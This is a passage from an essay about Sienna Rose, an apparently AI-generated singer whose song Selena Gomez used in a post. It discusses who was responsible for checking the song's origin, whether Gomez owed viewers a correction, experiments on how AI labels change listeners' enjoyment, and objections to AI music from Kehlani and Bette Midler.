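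Perhaps The A.V. Club meant that a musician ought to hear the difference. Recent experiments give this idea only limited support. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026), 71 people with musical training judged whether melodic excerpts came from a human, from AI or from the two together. Their answers were only very weakly related to the true source. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) found that musical experience made no significant difference. That experiment used instrumental pieces, which lacked the vocals that were among the cues listeners relied on in the Brazilian test by Figueiredo and colleagues.

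A brief check would probably have raised doubts about Sienna Rose, because speculation about her began in 2025, according to Stereogum. But a search might also have turned up the Nostalgic Records website, which listed the singer, called her "London-based" and praised her as "a storyteller of the heart", leaving anyone who found both unsure.

A celebrity who doubts that a singer is real has enough reason to choose another song, and loses nothing by doing so. But if every celebrity followed that rule, they would also avoid the unknown musicians whom the duty of care is supposed to help, because a real singer who is new, private and has never played a concert raises many of the same doubts.

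A search for the artist may expose an invented singer, but it would also miss much AI music because it won't reveal that a real singer generated the vocals. Walshe (2026), in *AI music has become ‘the Ozempic of the industry’*, argued that it is impossible to know who is using AI music tools, and wrote that Suno produces the equivalent of Spotify's whole catalogue every fortnight.

How much checking is reasonable also depends on what people can assume about a song with no label. The week before Stereogum's article, the musician will.i.am, who runs an AI company, compared music to oranges, saying that shoppers may look for organic ones but otherwise just buy oranges. Stereogum could not tell what he meant. One reading is that human-made music should carry the label and that nobody should assume anything about unlabeled music. That would have been premature in January 2026, because fully AI-generated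 music made up at most 3% of streams on Deezer, so a listener who assumed that a popular song was human-made would nearly always have been right.

The argument is therefore more convincing as advice than as a reason to blame Gomez. Anyone running an account with hundreds of millions of followers can take a few minutes to look up an unfamiliar singer, and this episode gave them a good reason to start. But few people were doing so on 12 January, and it isn't known whether Gomez chose the song.

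Several others were in a better position to check. Whoever released the songs knew how they were made. Nostalgic Records presented Sienna Rose as one of its artists, and several songs credited Broke, which had not answered the BBC's questions when the article appeared. Spotify could see how quickly the tracks arrived and could have tested the audio, as Deezer did. Meta probably supplied the song through Instagram's library, and if so, one check there would have saved every user from having to check.

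### Whether removing the song was enough

Removing the song from the post stopped it from leading more people to Sienna Rose but gave viewers no explanation. The case for a correction, which would have needed only one sentence, is that some viewers might have gone on believing the singer was real, and Gomez could reach them more easily than any newspaper could.

A correction would have had drawbacks. It would have put the act's name in front of the same audience again, when press coverage was already bringing it new listeners. Before Deezer's findings were public, it would also have cast doubt on a possibly real singer because of an argument on X. And as far as anyone has reported, Gomez said nothing about the singer in the post, so she had no false statement to withdraw.

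Removing the song seems proportionate, since it was only a background track. A short explanation would have helped, but Gomez would clearly have owed one only if she had praised the singer or taken money for the post.

In a later case, an AI-generated advertisement for Suno seemed to show the R&B singer Mary J. Blige embracing an AI-made song (Mumuni, 2026, *Suno Pulls Mary J. Blige’s AI Ad After Backlash*). Blige faced a backlash, and Suno withdrew the advertisement amid reports that the deal behind it was unauthorised. If those reports are right, the advertisement misled viewers about Blige's views, which calls for a public correction much more strongly than a song playing behind some photographs. The case also shows the risk of blaming a star for something before it is clear who approved it.

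### Whether music sounds worse "once you know"

The remark that the songs sound soulless "once you know" could mean two things. Knowing that the singer is AI-generated may make a listener notice a flaw that was already there, such as a singer who never strays from the melody. Or the listener may hear the same thing as before and judge it differently.

Some people, such as the TikTok critic Elosi57, noticed something before they knew that Sienna Rose was AI-generated. For everyone else, it is hard to tell whether they were reacting to the sound or to what they had learned, because they can't hear the song again without knowing. Researchers address this problem by playing the same recording to different people, or several recordings to the same people, while varying what they say about who made the music. If the ratings change with the label, the sound alone can't explain the difference.

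Stammer and colleagues told one group of listeners that AI had composed their 76 AI-generated instrumental clips, and told another that the clips came from film soundtracks. The second group liked the clips more and reported stronger emotions, and the gap in liking did not depend on genre. A third group, told to expect a mix of human and AI music, liked the clips no more than the group told that everything was AI, so suspecting that music is AI-made may reduce liking as much as being told it is. But the soundtrack label is an imperfect substitute for a human one, since people may expect film music to be moving. When the researchers adjusted for listeners' attitudes to AI and other personal differences, the gap in liking between the first two groups shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale and was no longer statistically significant.

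Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri gave 152 people two pairs of one-minute pieces of music, one pair calm and one upbeat. In each pair, one piece was generated by Suno and the other was composed by a human producer. Some listeners saw the correct labels, some saw them swapped and some saw none. In the calm pair, 41% of those who saw the correct labels preferred the AI piece, compared with 72% of those who saw the labels swapped. The swap also put an "AI" label on the human piece, so the difference reflects both labels.

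Most of the listeners who saw no labels guessed wrong about the calm pair. Of the 34 who preferred the calm AI piece, 32 thought a human had composed it. Across the experiment, people who strongly opposed AI in music still chose the AI pieces two times out of three. The experiment used only four pieces of music, so the exact percentages reflect those pieces as much as they reflect AI. But the results fit the Bluesky user's experience well, since they show that people can enjoy AI music when they think a human made it and prefer something else when they know it is AI.

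A third experiment, by Wu and Holmes (2026) in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, measured something closer to soul by asking 300 people whether they imagined a story while listening. They heard eight short piano clips, four by composers such as Mozart and Ravel and four that software had modelled on them. While each clip played, the screen named the composer as "Human" or "AI", but half of these labels were false. Listeners imagined a story less often under the "AI" label, whoever had really composed the clip. They also felt less strongly that the music was trying to express something.

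All of this music was instrumental, but Sienna Rose's songs have vocals. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) used three songs with vocals and told 400 British and American listeners that either a musician or an AI model had created and performed them. The label had no significant effect on any of the eight measures, which included liking, beauty and feeling moved. When the description was otherwise neutral, scores for positive responses were all slightly lower for AI, so the study may have missed a small effect. The listeners did not understand the Norwegian lyrics, which kept the words from affecting the results but also removed one of the main ways a singer seems to confide in an audience.

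| Experiment | What it measured | Presented as human | Presented as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | Liking, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 (as soundtracks) | 2.88 |
| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri | Preference for the AI piece, calm pair | 72% | 41% |
| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri | Preference for the AI piece, upbeat pair | 50% | 37% |
| Wu and Holmes | How often listeners imagined a story | 57% | 50% |
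| Fleckenstein and colleagues | Liking out of 100, neutral description | 64.8 | 60.7 (not significant) |

Other research is just as mixed. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies with human listeners and found that an AI label often lowered ratings but sometimes had no effect. In one of those studies, 64 people heard eight AI-generated pop songs with random labels, and the songs labelled as AI scored higher for positive emotion.

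In most of these experiments, listeners got the label before or during the music, while Sienna Rose's fans already liked her songs when they learned she was AI-generated. A study by Tubadji and colleagues (2021) came closer to the fans' situation. According to Stammer and colleagues, its participants rated the same pieces before and after learning where they came from, and the ratings of the AI music fell.

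The evidence makes it likely that learning a song's origin can change how people respond to it, even when the recording is the same. The effect is usually modest and varies widely by listener and kind of music. The reaction isn't irrational. If part of the pleasure of a soul ballad is the sense that a woman is describing her own heartbreak, a listener who learns that she doesn't exist has lost something real.

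Sienna Rose's listeners also learned at the same time that AI had probably made the music and that somebody had passed off an invented woman as real. None of the four experiments tested the effect of the second discovery. The closest evidence comes from another part of the work by Fleckenstein and colleagues, who described some of the songs' makers as having behaved badly, for instance by bullying young artists who had asked them for guidance. Those descriptions lowered liking by about seven points out of 100, whether the maker was human or AI. Some of the "soulless" reaction may therefore be resentment at being misled, which an honest profile might have prevented.

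### Kehlani on Xania Monet and Bette Midler on IngaRose

Being open about using AI does not satisfy every critic, however. Kehlani and Bette Midler both attacked acts that they knew used AI and whose makers had said so.

In September 2025, the American R&B singer Kehlani criticized a record deal, reportedly worth $3 million, for Xania Monet. Telisha Jones writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to generate the music. Kehlani felt that Jones was "doing none of the work", according to Billboard. Taken literally, the complaint is unfair to Jones because she writes the lyrics, but it is accurate about singing, playing and producing, skills that other R&B singers spend years learning.

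Lainey Gossip wondered whether this backlash had persuaded the people behind Sienna Rose to keep a low profile. The timing makes this possible, since Billboard reported Kehlani's remarks on 19 September and the run of 45 Sienna Rose tracks began nine days later. Nothing else supports the idea, but operators do have an incentive to hide their use of AI, because they may avoid criticism for months by doing so.

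On 21 August, Bette Midler condemned "Celebrate Me" on Instagram as "cultural genocide" (Lindsay, 2026, *Bette Midler Flames Chart-Topping AI Song as 'Cultural Genocide'*). The song, which had topped the American iTunes sales chart in April 2026, is by IngaRose, an AI-generated soul singer whose Instagram biography mentions both Suno and human-written lyrics. Midler wrote "It's a good song", but objected that a machine had stolen its riffs, its phrasing and even the catch in the voice from thousands of human artists.

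Midler's objection differs from the complaint that "once you know then it sounds soulless". Midler knew the song was AI-generated and still thought it was good, but considered it wrong because of how the software had learned to make it. Neither a blind test nor a better recording could answer that objection, because it depends on whether training on other people's recordings is theft. Suno denies that it is, comparing its model to a student who learns by listening widely.

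McKay (2026), in *BETTE MIDLER ACCUSES MILLIONS OF AMERICANS OF COMMITTING “CULTURAL GENOCIDE”*, replied that Midler's career consists of reworking other people's songs. McKay has a point about the word "genocide", but the comparison with cover versions is weak. A singer who records a cover credits the songwriter and owes them royalties, whereas the artists behind the silent album were protesting that AI companies had not asked permission.

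Midler's post also drew attention to "Celebrate Me" and probably led some curious people to play it. But her followers, unlike Gomez's, knew the song was AI-generated. If attention alone were the harm, critics of AI music would be as much at fault as Gomez.
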